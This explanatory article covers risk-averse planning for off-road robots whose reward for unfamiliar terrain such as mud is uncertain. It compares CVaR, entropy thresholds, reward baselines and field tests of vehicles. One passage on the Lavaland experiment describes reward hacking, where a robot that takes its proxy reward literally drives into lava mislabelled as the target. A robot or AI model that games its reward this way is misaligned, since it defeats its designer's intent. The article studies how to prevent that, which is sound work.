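The following table applies these rules to the three-terrain posterior after one demonstration:

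| Rule | Asphalt | Grass | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.07 | −1.07 | −0.50 |
| CVaR, worst half | −0.70 | −1.84 | −1.50 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | −1.32 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Worst case | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

Moving from the mean to the average of the worst half lowers the value of mud by a full point and that of the other two terrains by 0.77 each, so CVaR does penalise mud for being unknown. But grass had a much lower mean, so the robot would still drive through mud to avoid it. More demonstrations at the same fork widen the gap between grass and mud. After a hundred, the average of the worst half is 0.71 for asphalt, −2.00 for grass and still −1.50 for mud.

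Using a smaller tail can make mud score as low as grass, but never lower. All three terrains started with the same prior. Each time the driver avoids grass, probability moves from higher grass weights to lower ones, while the weight for mud keeps its prior distribution. The worst cases for grass are therefore at least as bad as those for mud, whatever fraction of the distribution the tail covers.

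CVaR does single out mud when the evidence also limits how bad grass can be. Suppose the driver chooses asphalt over grass a hundred times and two cells of grass over two cells of loose rock a hundred times. The weight of grass must then lie between those of asphalt and rock, and it is −1 or 0 with equal probability. Grass and mud have the same mean, −0.50, but the worst half averages −1.00 for grass and −1.50 for mud, so the robot now prefers grass, the surface it knows. Someone collecting demonstrations could therefore make CVaR more useful by including places where the driver accepts a mediocre surface to avoid a worse one.

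Brown and colleagues let the user mix CVaR with the mean:

score = λ × E[X] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[X]

The parameter λ sets the weight on the mean relative to the tail, from the tail alone at λ = 0 to the mean alone at λ = 1. One test used a factory machine whose parts are expensive to replace. Leaving the parts in place is usually cheap but occasionally ruinous, and the danger grows as the machine ages. The test used 2,000 sampled reward functions and took the worst 1% as the tail. Planning with the mean alone never replaced any parts. Planning with only the tail, measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), always replaced them in the oldest of four stages and sometimes replaced them in the two stages before that. Intermediate values of λ improved the tail a lot while lowering expected reward only slightly.

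Estimating CVaR over a small tail requires many samples. *RCSP* (2026), a planning method for robot navigation, includes a proof that the bound on the error of a sampled CVaR grows in proportion to 1/q, where q is the fraction of outcomes in the tail. The bound is therefore ten times looser for the worst 5% than for the worst half. In practice, samples can be scarce. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023), Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues trained an ensemble of 16 neural networks to predict costs and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The worst tenth of 16 networks is fewer than two, so CVaR at that level depends mostly on the single most pessimistic network.

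There is also no settled way to choose the fraction. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues left this as an open problem, since the right level may depend on speed, surroundings and the operator's preference. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) ties it to speed. The vehicle becomes slightly more cautious whenever it exceeds a set speed, and slightly less cautious whenever it falls below another, so that caution does not leave it stuck. A possible drawback is that a vehicle that slows down in front of unfamiliar ground will gradually become more willing to cross it.

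### A threshold on entropy

Ellis and colleagues set a threshold on normalised entropy, their measure of how uncertain each terrain's weight is:

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k) / log₂ 4, summed over the four possible values k

If H is at least 1 − ε, the terrain gets the lowest possible weight, here −2. Otherwise it gets its mean weight. A larger ε lowers the threshold and makes the robot more cautious. The robot applies the rule once, at the end of training, and then plans with a single set of weights. Ellis and colleagues did this to save computation in the field and to make the robot's choices traceable.

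The divisor above is the logarithm of the number of values that one weight can take, four. Their article instead prints the logarithm of the number of reward functions, 64. A distribution over four values has an entropy of at most 2 bits, and log₂ 64 is 6, so the printed formula could never give more than about 0.33. The values near 1 that they report for grass and mud are possible only with the first divisor.

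In the worked example, a threshold of 0.95 (ε = 0.05) has the following effect:

| | Asphalt | Grass | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Resulting weight | 0.07 | −1.07 | −2.00 |

Mud is now the worst surface. The robot will cross up to 18 cells of grass to avoid ten cells of mud, but with the mean weights it would cross only four.

Asphalt and grass have the same entropy because their distributions are mirror images, one leaning towards high values and the other towards low ones. Entropy measures only how evenly the probability is spread, so below the threshold the robot needs the mean to distinguish terrain that is probably good from terrain that is probably bad. Above the threshold, the rule treats unknown terrain as if it were known to be the worst, which is a policy rather than something the robot has inferred.

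The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.85, all three terrains would get −2 and the robot would again take the shortest route. More demonstrations make the threshold easier to choose. The entropy of asphalt and grass falls to 0.63 after ten demonstrations and to 0.30 after a hundred, while mud stays at 1.00, so a wide range of thresholds would then separate mud from the other two.

The posterior that Ellis and colleagues computed left a much narrower range of thresholds that would single out mud, the terrain the driver had never encountered. Mud had an entropy of 0.981 and grass, which the driver had avoided, had 0.974, so the threshold would have had to fall between those values. Neither terrain reached the threshold they used, 0.99, so the weights in their simulation are the posterior means. The same is true of their model with an informative prior, where the entropies were lower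 still. They report that with a threshold of 0.95, grass and mud would both have received −2, and the robot would have had no preference between them.

### What is the reward measured against?

A worst-case rule can change its choice when nothing about the options has changed except the zero point of the scale. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the problem in the appendix to their article. Suppose the posterior contains two reward functions. Option A is worth +5 under one and −1 under the other, and option B is worth 0 under both. The planner can use these numbers as they stand, or it can measure everything relative to A by subtracting A's reward:

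| | First reward | Second reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, relative to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, relative to A | −5 | +1 | −5 |

A planner that chooses the option with the better worst case picks B with the original numbers, but picks A once A's reward is subtracted from both options under each reward function. The subtraction leaves the difference between the options unchanged under every reward function, and that difference is all that matters to someone who knows which reward function is true. A planner that maximises expected reward makes the same choice either way, because the subtraction lowers the expected reward of both options equally.

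The training evidence does not determine where the zero point of the reward scale should be, because the choice at the fork depended only on the difference between the asphalt and grass weights. But a worst-case planner's behaviour also depends on the overall level of the two weights, which in the example comes entirely from the prior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose three baselines to subtract from the reward. The first is the reward of the robot's initial state, which makes that state worth zero under every candidate. If the candidates disagree strongly about everything else, the robot tends to stay where it is, which seems sensible for a robot parked on asphalt. A robot that starts in mud would do the opposite of what its designer wants. Mud would be worth zero under every candidate, while asphalt would have a worst case of −2 − 1 = −3, from the candidate in which asphalt is terrible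 and mud is good.

Another baseline is the average feature counts from training, φ̃. The planner then evaluates how much worse a route might be than the driving the designer or demonstrator approved, and imitates that driving when uncertain. At the fork, the approved route was all asphalt, so each cell's score becomes its weight minus the asphalt weight. Asphalt scores 0 under every candidate, while grass and mud both have a worst case of −3, so a robot choosing between routes of equal length stays on the road. Without a baseline, all three surfaces had a worst case of −2.

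The remaining baseline compares a route with all the others. The planner subtracts the logarithm of Z(w) from the route's reward, where Z(w) is the sum of exponentials from maximum entropy IRL, taken over all possible routes. The result is the logarithm of the probability that a maximum entropy demonstrator with that reward would choose the route. The worst cases for options A and B are −1.31 and −5.01, so the planner chooses A. It rejects B because a demonstrator would be very unlikely to choose B if the first reward function were true.

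In the preliminary comparison, the training feature counts worked best as a baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, since the robot could usually find a route like the ones from training even when there was lava on the map. They expect the best baseline to depend on the situation. For example, a robot in a landscape with no asphalt would have little from training to imitate.

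CVaR has the same problem, as an experiment by Brown and colleagues shows. In a small grid of white and red cells, a demonstrator reached the exit over white cells only. The robot then started in a part of the grid where it had seen no demonstration, and the shortest way out crossed red. With 2,000 posterior samples and the worst 5% as the tail, a robot that maximised the CVaR of its reward cut through a red cell, because some samples also penalised white cells and gave a long white detour a low reward. When Brown and colleagues instead measured the reward relative to the demonstrator's, the robot avoided red completely. The demonstrator had also crossed white cells, so the penalty for white largely cancelled out and the possible penalty for red remained.

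According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which extends the method to larger problems, a robot measured against a demonstrator stays close to the demonstrator's behaviour where the weights are uncertain. But where the posterior is confident that some states are good or bad, the robot can visit the good ones more often than the demonstrator did and the bad ones less often.

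### Cell by cell or route by route

A costmap has one number per cell, so computing the caution per cell is convenient too. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues use 16 networks, each of which produces a complete costmap. They take the CVaR of the 16 values in every cell, and the planner adds up the results along each route. *TravSUITE* also works cell by cell, but it uses a single network that predicts a distribution of costs for each cell. As the vehicle becomes more cautious, a cell's cost rises steeply if its distribution is broad and barely changes if it is narrow.

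Scoring each cell separately and adding the scores ignores whether the errors in different cells are correlated. Suppose the robot has seen neither mud nor snow, and the two weights are independent and uniform over the four values from −2 to 1. The worst half of each weight's values averages −1.50 per cell, so a route over ten cells of mud and a route over five cells of mud and five of snow both score −15. That is correct for the mud route, because all ten cells share one weight. On the mixed route, one surface may turn out well when the other turns out badly, so the worst half of the possible totals averages only −11.25. If the alternative to the mixed route is seven cells of grass at −1.84 each, or −12.9 in total, a planner that adds up cell scores chooses the grass, while one that scores whole routes chooses the mixed route.

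Summing CVaR over cells can therefore make a route look worse than it is, but never better. Simulating possible terrain by drawing each cell independently can make a route look safer than it is, because good and bad draws tend to cancel out, especially over a long stretch of the same terrain. If ten cells of mud share one weight, their total has a standard deviation of 11.2. Independent draws would reduce this to 3.5, and would reduce the probability that every cell is worth −2 from one in four to about one in a million.

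*ProTerrain* (Raja, Agishev and colleagues, 2025) measured how this mistake affects predictions of terrain and motion, but did not involve rewards. Its network uses camera images to predict the height of the ground in a grid of 128 × 128 cells, each 10 centimetres wide, with a variance for every cell. The usual way to generate a possible terrain is to add separate random noise to each cell, which produces a jagged surface unlike any real hillside. ProTerrain first blurs the noise with a fixed filter, so neighbouring cells receive similar errors and the surface varies smoothly. The blur also avoids the need to store how every cell varies with every other, which would take more than two gigabytes for one map. A physics simulator then drives a virtual robot over each sampled terrain.

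Raja and colleagues tested the predictions on recordings of two tracked robots in tall grass, mud and undergrowth. When the network had learned only from the measured shape of the ground, the average error of the predicted path was 2.43 with independent noise and 0.66 with correlated noise. The energy score, which is lower when the sampled paths cluster around the true one, fell from 15.7 with independent noise to 4.3 with correlated noise. The path errors were much closer, at 0.72 and 0.64, when training also used ground heights reconstructed from where the robots had driven. A version that predicted a single terrain without uncertainty had an error of 0.66 in both settings, so correlated noise did little to improve the accuracy of the average prediction. Its benefit was a believable range of outcomes, which independent noise did not provide.

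These results concern aleatoric uncertainty, such as sensor noise and hidden ground, and Raja and colleagues did not use the predictions to plan routes. But the same arithmetic applies to an uncertain reward. A robot with a linear reward model gets the correlations right if it draws one complete set of weights at a time and scores the whole route with it, because every muddy cell then has the same weight. If it drew a new mud weight for each cell, it would lose those correlations, as in the jagged hillside.

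Evaluating whole routes makes the search harder, because the planner can no longer build the best route from the costs of individual cells. One practical compromise is to generate a limited number of candidate routes and evaluate each as a whole. *EGT* (2026) does this for motion on rough ground. For each candidate route, a learned model samples several complete drives that the robot might make when trying to follow it. The planner discards routes that look unsafe across those drives and ranks the rest by cost. A planner with an uncertain reward could score each candidate route under every sampled set of weights and take the CVaR of the totals. With a linear model this takes little computation, because the planner has to count the cells of each terrain only once per route, but it can only choose the best of the routes it was given.

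## Does the method keep robots off dangerous terrain in experiments?

Researchers have tested uncertain rewards and costs in a small grid world, in a simulated village and on real off-road vehicles. The cautious robots usually spent less time on terrain they had reason to be unsure about. It is harder to tell how much the uncertainty contributed, because a robot will also avoid a surface if its reward function gives that surface a low value.

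### Lava in a grid world

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in 2017, in a grid world they called Lavaland. A robot moves up, down, left or right over cells of dirt, grass and lava towards a target. The designer wants the robot to arrive quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. However, the designer writes the proxy reward for a training map with 70% dirt, 30% grass and no lava. The test maps have 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell.

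A robot that ignores lava would often run into it, even if only 5% of cells are lava. If the lava cells were scattered independently, a route of 20 cells would hit at least one of them 64% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the maps favour neighbouring cells of the same type, so the lava tends to form patches.

The researchers compared robots under four conditions. One robot took the proxy reward literally. The others used inverse reward design (IRD) to infer a posterior over reward functions, with one of two approximations of the normaliser, and then planned for the worst reward function sampled from it.

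In the side-effect condition, the robot receives a correct label for every cell, including lava. As in the mud example, it has a feature for the new terrain but no evidence about that feature's weight. The researchers drew the proxy reward at random, so its weight for lava was arbitrary, but the literal robot still acted on that weight.

The second condition tested reward hacking, in which a robot scores well on the written reward while missing its purpose. The robot has two sensors, and each labels a cell as dirt, grass or target. The sensors always agree in training, so only the sum of their weights for a label affects how the robot drives. On the test maps, lava looks like grass to the first sensor and like a target to the second. Suppose a target should be worth 1 and grass −0.2. One reward function might rely entirely on the first sensor and another entirely on the second. Both functions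 produce the same driving in training, but the first function gives lava −0.2 and the second gives it 1. A robot that took the second function literally would drive to the lava as if it were the target. A worst-case planner that considers both functions values lava at −0.2 and a real target at 1, so it goes to the real target.

In both conditions, the robots with a posterior did substantially better than the literal robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their avoidance of lava as reliable. They also call these conditions unrealistic, because a designer who had never thought of lava would be unlikely to have built a lava detector.

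The other two conditions had no terrain labels. Each cell instead produced 50 measurements, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose mean and spread depended on the hidden terrain type. The designer wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In one of these conditions, the designer used 1,000 examples of the known terrains to fit a linear function from the raw measurements to these rewards.

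A robot can become uncertain about lava without a lava feature. For example, suppose it measures colour, roughness and heat, and that dirt, grass and targets differ in colour and roughness but are all cold. The weight on heat then doesn't affect how the robot drives in training, so the posterior includes candidate reward functions that penalise heat heavily and others that reward it. Lava is hot, so the candidates score it differently, and a worst-case planner avoids it. In Lavaland, the results with raw measurements were much like those with correct labels.

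In the remaining version, the designer trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and target, and based the rewards on its output. Every robot did worse in this version. The classifier has no label for lava, so it labels each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. A single lava cell labelled as target can attract the literal robot, because the reward for a target is ten times the reward for dirt. If a map has five lava cells and each has a one-in-three chance of being labelled as target, the chance of at least one false target is 87%.

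According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, another difficulty for the robots with a posterior was that they had to fit a linear reward function to training behaviour that now came from a planner given only classified terrain. A small change in the measurements can switch a classifier's output from "dirt" to "grass", and a linear function cannot reproduce that jump. The inference therefore had to find a function that roughly matched the behaviour while also estimating how uncertain that function was. Matching the behaviour was much easier when the designer's reward was itself linear in the raw measurements.

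The Lavaland experiment showed that the mechanism can work, but the setting was favourable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planning rule after comparing several rules on the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, so the rule had already performed well on two of the four conditions. No person designed a reward for the experiment. The outcome measure also counts only lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score, and the measure does not show how far the cautious robots detoured.

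### Mud in a simulated village

The 2021 experiment by Ellis and colleagues does report the length of the detours. A Clearpath Warthog, a large wheeled robot, drove to a goal in a three-dimensional simulation of a village with buildings, trees and parked vehicles. The researchers trained three reward models on the same demonstrations, which included no mud. Two were Bayesian models with 64 candidate reward functions, one with a nearly uniform prior and one with an informative prior based on a Dirichlet distribution. The third was ordinary maximum entropy IRL.

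With each model, the robot drove five times from the same start to the same goal in each of three test scenarios, which makes 45 runs. Repeated runs differed because the robot's maps were imperfect. Each entry in the table gives the average share of the time the robot spent in mud, with the average path length in brackets:

| Reward model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
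| Bayesian, uniform prior | 20.9% (335.8) | 0% (436.0) | 0% (454.6) |
| Bayesian, Dirichlet prior | 6.2% (343.4) | 0% (431.0) | 0% (492.6) |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 31.2% (327.0) | 17.2% (267.2) | 89.9% (465.0) |

Ellis and colleagues call the share of time spent in mud "risk", although it measures exposure to mud, which they assume is harmful. The share was lower with both Bayesian models in every scenario.

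The extra distance needed to avoid mud varied a lot between scenarios. In the second scenario, the robot with the uniform prior drove 63% farther than the one with maximum entropy IRL. Assuming constant speed, the shorter route crossed about 46 units of mud, and avoiding them took about 215 extra units of other ground. In the third scenario, the maximum entropy robot spent nine-tenths of its time in mud, and its route was still slightly longer than the mud-free one. This is probably because its reward model ranked mud above grass, so it drove farther to stay off the grass.

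In the first scenario, even the Bayesian robots drove through some mud. A low weight reduces the reward for a route through mud, but the planner will still choose that route when the alternatives have even lower reward.

Ellis and colleagues compared the Dirichlet model with maximum entropy IRL. The difference in time spent in mud was significant in all three scenarios, with p-values below 0.0005, but the difference in path length was significant only in the second. Each test compares five runs of each model between one start and one goal, so the small p-values rule out mapping noise as the explanation within that scenario. The tests give little evidence of how the models would compare in another village or with another driver, since all the runs used the same set of demonstrations.

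The simulation also avoided the problem that caused the most trouble in Lavaland, because mud was correctly labeled and had its own feature. The robot also mapped the village in advance. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a separate feature for terrain like mud, and they suggest learning features from raw sensor data in future work.

### What kept the robot out of the mud?

In Ellis and colleagues' tables, the entropy for mud is below the threshold in both Bayesian models. Under their published rule, both robots therefore planned with posterior means and never reacted to the uncertainty. This suggests that the low mud weights have a different explanation from the high uncertainty to which Ellis and colleagues attribute them, though the article does not draw this conclusion itself.

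The means were enough to change the routes. Subtracting each terrain's weight from that of asphalt shows how much the planner lost by driving over one cell of it instead of one cell of asphalt:

| Reward model | Loss per cell of grass | Loss per cell of mud |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.26 | 1.69 |
| Bayesian, Dirichlet prior | 1.69 | 2.25 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.87 | 0.57 |

With either Bayesian model, mud costs about a third more than grass. With maximum entropy IRL it costs about a third less.

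Most of the loss for mud comes from the values that the researchers allowed for each weight, −2, −1, 0 and 1, which average −0.5. The demonstrations pushed asphalt's weight to 1, the top of the range, so a terrain with no evidence would start out 1.5 below it. Replacing −2 with −20 would have moved the prior mean for mud to −5 with no new demonstrations. The prior also excludes candidates with three equal weights, which probably accounts for the rest of the loss under the uniform prior.

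The Dirichlet prior provides further evidence that uncertainty did not keep the robot out of mud. It left the robot less uncertain about mud than the uniform prior did, so if uncertainty were responsible, the robot should have spent more time in mud. Instead, in the first scenario it spent 6.2% of its time there, compared with 20.9% under the uniform prior. The lower mean explains this better, since a larger loss per muddy cell justifies a longer detour.

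Whether grass or mud ranks higher also depends on how the researchers modelled the driver. In the worked example with a fork, mud had a higher posterior mean than grass, because every drive over asphalt counted as evidence against grass. With that model of the driver, planning with posterior means could have sent this robot into the mud as well.

Under the uniform prior, a threshold of 0.95 would have let uncertainty affect the result, but only by giving grass and mud the same weight. With the threshold that Ellis and colleagues used, the experiment mainly compares two ways of setting the weight for mud, which the demonstrations leave out. Maximum entropy IRL left it at its starting value of zero, and the Bayesian models put it near or below the middle of the allowed range, well below asphalt. Setting the mud weight to −0.687 by hand in the same reward function would have given the planner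 the same costmap and should have produced the same driving, without any posterior. The prior still has some practical value, because it supplies a default for every feature missing from the demonstrations, and here that default worked better than zero. But the experiment does not test whether a robot that reacts to the width of its posterior is safer than one that does not.

### An all-terrain vehicle in tall grass

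The 2023 study by Triest and colleagues directly varied how a real vehicle reacted to uncertainty. They fitted a Yamaha Viking all-terrain vehicle with a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and trained 16 neural networks on about an hour of human driving. Each network produced a costmap of the surrounding 80 by 80 metres from 12 measurements per cell, such as height, slope and roughness. The vehicle combined the 16 costs for each cell according to a chosen level of CVaR.

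It drove a course of 1.6 kilometres near Pittsburgh, over slopes and through tall grass, with GPS waypoints every 50 metres. A safety driver took over if the vehicle was about to hit an obstacle or passed a waypoint at a distance of more than four metres. The baseline assigned costs by hand, according to how high the objects in a cell stood. The three learned versions differed only in how they combined the 16 networks:

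| Method | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made baseline | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
| Average of the most optimistic tenth (CVaR −0.9) | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
| Mean of all 16 networks (CVaR 0) | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
| Average of the most pessimistic tenth (CVaR 0.9) | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

The vehicle went around patches of moderately high grass at the pessimistic setting but drove through taller ones at the optimistic setting. At one spot with grass about 25 centimetres high, the baseline and some of the learned versions went straight across, while the pessimistic version took a longer route. Compared with the mean, the pessimistic setting added 94 metres of autonomous driving and about 50 seconds, or 11% of the driving time.

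The extra caution did not reduce the number of interventions. The abstract reports 57% fewer interventions than the baseline. That figure matches the drop from seven to three, which came from the version that used the mean and ignored disagreement among the networks. The learned costs may well have helped, but these results give no sign that planning for the pessimistic tail helped further.

They don't show that it failed to help, either, because the table has only one run per setting, and a difference between three and four interventions could easily come from chance. Even the improvement over the baseline is uncertain. If the two methods were equally good and interventions happened independently, ten interventions would split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time.

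The intervention count also includes both missed waypoints and impending crashes. A vehicle that avoids tall grass may miss a waypoint inside it, so pessimism could cause some interventions while preventing others. The terrain was also familiar to the vehicle, since the training drives included tall grass, bushes and steep gravel slopes. The results on this course therefore provide little evidence about surfaces that are absent from training.

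When Triest and colleagues replaced the neural networks with 16 simpler, linear cost functions, the costmap stayed almost the same at every level of CVaR. The linear functions hardly disagreed, so there was no tail of high cost estimates for the planner to avoid. Their agreement does not prove that the drives determined the costs, because 16 copies of maximum entropy IRL that all started with a mud weight of zero would all finish with zero.

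### Cones on a snowy course

The most relevant field test so far appeared in October 2026 in *TravSUITE*. Triest and colleagues tested a vehicle on a snow-covered 1.4-kilometre course with vegetation and several man-made obstacles, and they blocked the trail with traffic cones, which were absent from training. The vehicle had learned from expert drives at the same site, which were part of a four-hour collection recorded across all four seasons.

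The researchers compared four ways of producing a costmap. The main network learned costs from the expert's driving and was also trained to complete the map, which means predicting ground that the sensors had not yet seen. The vehicle ran once with the mean of the network's predicted cost distribution and once with a CVaR level that it adjusted according to its speed. A third version applied a hand-designed cost formula to the completed map, with coefficients tuned on the demonstrations. The fourth was a smaller network that had not learned to complete the map. Collisions in this table are also included among the interventions:

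| Costmap | Collisions | Interventions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network, mean cost | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Main network, CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |
| Hand-designed formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Smaller network, no map completion | 1 | 4 | 4.33 m/s |

The first two rows use the same network, so comparing them isolates the effect of caution. With CVaR, the vehicle had no collisions and one fewer intervention, but it drove about 6% slower, which adds about 20 seconds on a course of this length.

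In the costmaps, the mean cost of the cones was too low, so the vehicle planned a path through them. The hand-designed formula did not distinguish the cones well enough from the tall vegetation beside the trail. CVaR raised their cost enough that the vehicle left the trail and went around them through the grass. For most of the course, the vehicle stayed at its highest level of caution, which averages the worst fifth of the predicted costs. It needed lower levels in a few places with denser vegetation.

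This is better evidence for the safety value of uncertainty than the 2023 course provided, because the test included an unfamiliar object and the costmaps show why the behaviour changed. But the counts are still very small. If two runs are equally safe, two independent collisions will both fall in the same run half the time. Suppose the vehicle really averaged two interventions per run without CVaR and one with it. By the usual sample-size formula for counts, researchers would need about 24 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

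The abstract of *TravSUITE* gives a more impressive figure, 80% fewer navigation errors, for the combination of map completion and caution. This appears to come from a comparison with the smaller network, whose collisions and interventions add up to five errors, compared with one for the cautious version. That sum counts each collision twice. Interventions alone fall from four to one.

Another limitation is that the network's cost distribution is not a posterior over reward functions. It came from a single network, and training did not guarantee that it would be wide for objects the network had never seen, though it happened to be wide enough for the cones. The researchers call their uncertainty estimate rudimentary and expect that a more principled one might do better on unfamiliar inputs.

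Neither vehicle study tested a version that was equally cautious but ignored uncertainty. CVaR raises many costs at once, and a vehicle might also go around cones if its engineers multiplied all costs by some factor, so that every obstacle counted for more relative to distance. If that vehicle avoided the cones just as well at the same speed, the spread of the predictions would have contributed nothing. The spread would have been useful if the vehicle could avoid the cones only by also refusing to cross harmless grass.

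Some newer systems make it easier to compare a robot's behavior with and without a penalty for uncertainty. *ProTrav* (2026) describes a planner for a simulated Husky robot that adds a multiple of its uncertainty about terrain to the expected cost. The researchers set the multiplier to 1.645 (95% one-sided confidence), 0.842 (80%) or 0 (no allowance for uncertainty). At 0, the planner still calculates expected cost from the same samples of possible terrain, so only the penalty for uncertainty changes. The four-legged robot in *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) keeps uncertainty in a map layer separate from the predicted properties of the ground. Its operators can adjust the penalty for uncertainty without retraining the predictor, and an experimenter could use the same control to switch the penalty off.

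Tests on other real robots are encouraging, though they involve uncertainty about how the robot will move rather than about what a designer wants. In the hardware experiments of *EVORA* (2023), avoiding terrain with unreliable traction predictions improved the success rate and reduced interventions. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) reports a test in which a ramp two centimetres high was placed as an anomaly in the way of a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. The uncertainty-based costmap showed a higher cost near the ramp, while a costmap based on roughness missed the ramp's effect on the robot's motion and one based on obstacles did not register the ramp as a hazard. In simulation, the same method had the highest median progress towards the goal over 20 planning runs, and its results varied least. The ramp test shows that the costmap reacted to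 something unusual, but it does not show how often the robot would otherwise have stumbled.

Such results are hard to compare across studies because each team uses its own vehicle, course and rules for intervening. *SALON* (2024), a study of vehicles that adapt to new terrain as they drive, calls for a common benchmark for off-road autonomy. It notes that reducing interventions often means driving more slowly, and that how much each matters depends on the vehicle and its user. On the snowy course, the hand-designed formula had one collision at 5.23 metres per second and the cautious network had none at 4.49. An operator might reasonably choose the formula for an urgent delivery in a cheap vehicle, but would probably choose the network with a passenger on board.

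## How can a robot notice terrain for which it has no feature?

In the three-terrain example, the posterior stays wide for mud because mud has its own feature. On a real robot, that feature comes from perception software, usually a classifier that assigns each patch of ground to one of a fixed list of terrains. If mud isn't on the list, the classifier labels it as one of the other terrains.

Suppose the list contains only asphalt and grass, and the classifier labels a stretch of mud as asphalt. The planner then uses the weight for asphalt. If it averages the worst half of the posterior, it would score ten cells of this mislabelled mud at −7.0 after one demonstration, because the robot is still unsure about asphalt. After a hundred demonstrations, the same cells would score +7.1, although they would score −15.0 if labelled correctly. Each further drive on real asphalt makes the robot more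 confident in the weight it wrongly applies to mud. The classifier condition in Lavaland had the same weakness.

The classifier's own probabilities may not reveal the mistake. Imagine a classifier that looks only at greenness, g, on a scale from 0 to 1:

P(asphalt) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (0.5 − g)))

The classifier assigns a 95% probability of asphalt to asphalt with a greenness of 0.20, and 99% to mud with a greenness of 0.05. It is therefore more confident about mud than about asphalt, which it was trained on. Because the probabilities for asphalt and grass must add up to one, 99% means that asphalt fits much better than grass, and the classifier cannot indicate that neither fits.

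A reward model that works on raw measurements can avoid this, as it did in Lavaland. But camera images and lidar scans contain so many measurements that robots usually summarise them with neural networks, and the warning about new terrain then has to come from the network.

### What it is, what it is worth and how the vehicle will move

A robot can be uncertain about unfamiliar ground in several ways, and different data reduces each kind of uncertainty:

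| Unknown | Example | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| What the ground is | A brown patch could be mud or dry soil | Labelled images of both |
| What the ground is worth | The robot recognises a flower bed, but no demonstration went near one | A person's drives around flower beds |
| How the vehicle will move | The robot recognises wet grass and may cross it, but has never driven on it | Recordings of commanded and achieved speed on wet grass |

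A good model of the robot's motion gives no warning about the flower bed, because the wheels would grip there perfectly well.

Uncertainty about a cell's terrain label can outweigh uncertainty about the reward weights. Suppose a cell is equally likely to be asphalt or grass, and after a hundred demonstrations the weights for the two have means of 0.85 and −1.85, each with a standard deviation of 0.35. The variance of the cell's value is 0.35² from the weights plus 1.35² from the label, since each mean lies 1.35 from the midpoint. The label accounts for 94% of the variance, so a clearer image would help far more than another hundred demonstrations.

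Existing systems measure different parts of a robot's uncertainty about terrain. The 16 networks that Triest and colleagues trained in 2023 map lidar measurements directly to a cost, so their disagreement mixes uncertainty about what the terrain is with uncertainty about what cost to assign it. *EVORA* takes terrain labels as given and predicts traction, the ratio of achieved to commanded speed.

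### Ensembles and dropout

A useful warning signal has to rise on new inputs and fall once the robot has relevant data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reported that, for images, epistemic uncertainty increased considerably on test data far from the training set and decreased as the training set grew, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant.

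One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several networks on the same task, each from different random starting values and often on its own random resampling of the data. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer wherever there is data. Nothing makes them agree elsewhere, so their answers should differ on new terrain.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe ensembles in which each network predicts a mean and a variance. The variance of the combined prediction is then

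total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' means

The average of the networks' variances represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means represents epistemic uncertainty. In an invented example, three networks predict a mean traction of 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71 on wet grass, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard deviation of the three means is only 0.008, so the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric. On mud, the networks predict means of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard deviation of these means is 0.29, so the uncertainty is mostly epistemic and data about mud would be valuable.

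Frauenknecht and colleagues use a learned model of a robot's motion, made up of an ensemble of networks, only where the networks' disagreement stays below a threshold. With this method, a small one-wheeled racing robot outperformed a conventional model-based controller after 11 minutes of real driving. Their argument assumes that the networks are flexible enough to represent the robot's motion and that the ensemble is right on average within the trusted region.

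Disagreement among networks doesn't reveal an error they all share. The networks usually receive the same sensor readings and learn from the same drives. If black ice and asphalt produce identical readings, even a thousand networks will agree about the ice as closely as they do about asphalt. Even if the readings differ, every network may have learned that flat ground gives good grip. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which uses disagreement to discount rewards, explicitly assumes that a function of uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. That assumption would fail on the ice, where the networks would agree on a badly wrong reward.

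Running several networks also takes time and memory. Monte Carlo dropout gets many outputs from one network instead. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on any single unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but to estimate uncertainty they leave it on, process the same input many times and measure the spread of the outputs. The spread tends to be larger for new inputs, because the network has been trained to give similar outputs with different units missing only on familiar ones.

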